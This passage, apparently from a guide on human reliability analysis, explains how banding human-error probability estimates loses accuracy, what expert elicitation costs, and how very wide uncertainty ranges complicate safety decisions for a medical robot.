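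Rounding an estimate of human error to a category loses more accuracy when the category is wider. Suppose 72% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true rate, as in Kirwan's test. Rounding them to the middle of bands that each span a factor of ten would increase their typical error by only about 5% on a logarithmic scale. Using bands as wide as the military standard's "remote", which spans a factor of 1,000, would increase it by about 37%. An analyst can therefore round 0.0087 to 0.01 and add a range without losing useful information, but should not replace the number with a very broad category.

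### Cost and very wide ranges

Expert estimates can take fairly little time. Comer and colleagues found that an expert needs about 30 minutes to estimate 35 error probabilities with their ranges, and they recommend at least six experts. For six, that is three hours of expert time, plus instructions, preparation and analysis. The NRC's three workshops take much longer, and it advises analysts to collect data instead where they can. *Simplified Expert Elicitation Procedure for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* describes a simpler process for NRC staff who assess incidents and previously consulted experts informally.

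The developers of a new device may struggle to find suitable experts. Only three doctors had tried the first version of the TER robot, and its designers had an interest in low estimates. The team could have asked nurses who set up similar equipment, but those nurses had never used the robot.

A more serious objection is that ranges reflecting the real uncertainty can be too wide to guide a decision. The range for injury from an early setting spans a factor of 300, and correcting for overconfidence would widen it further. The team could not use it to rank the two errors or to show that the robot was safe. Replacing the range with a word would only hide this problem.

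If no affordable study would narrow the range enough, the team can look for a remedy that works at both ends of the range, such as a reliable cap on the air supply.
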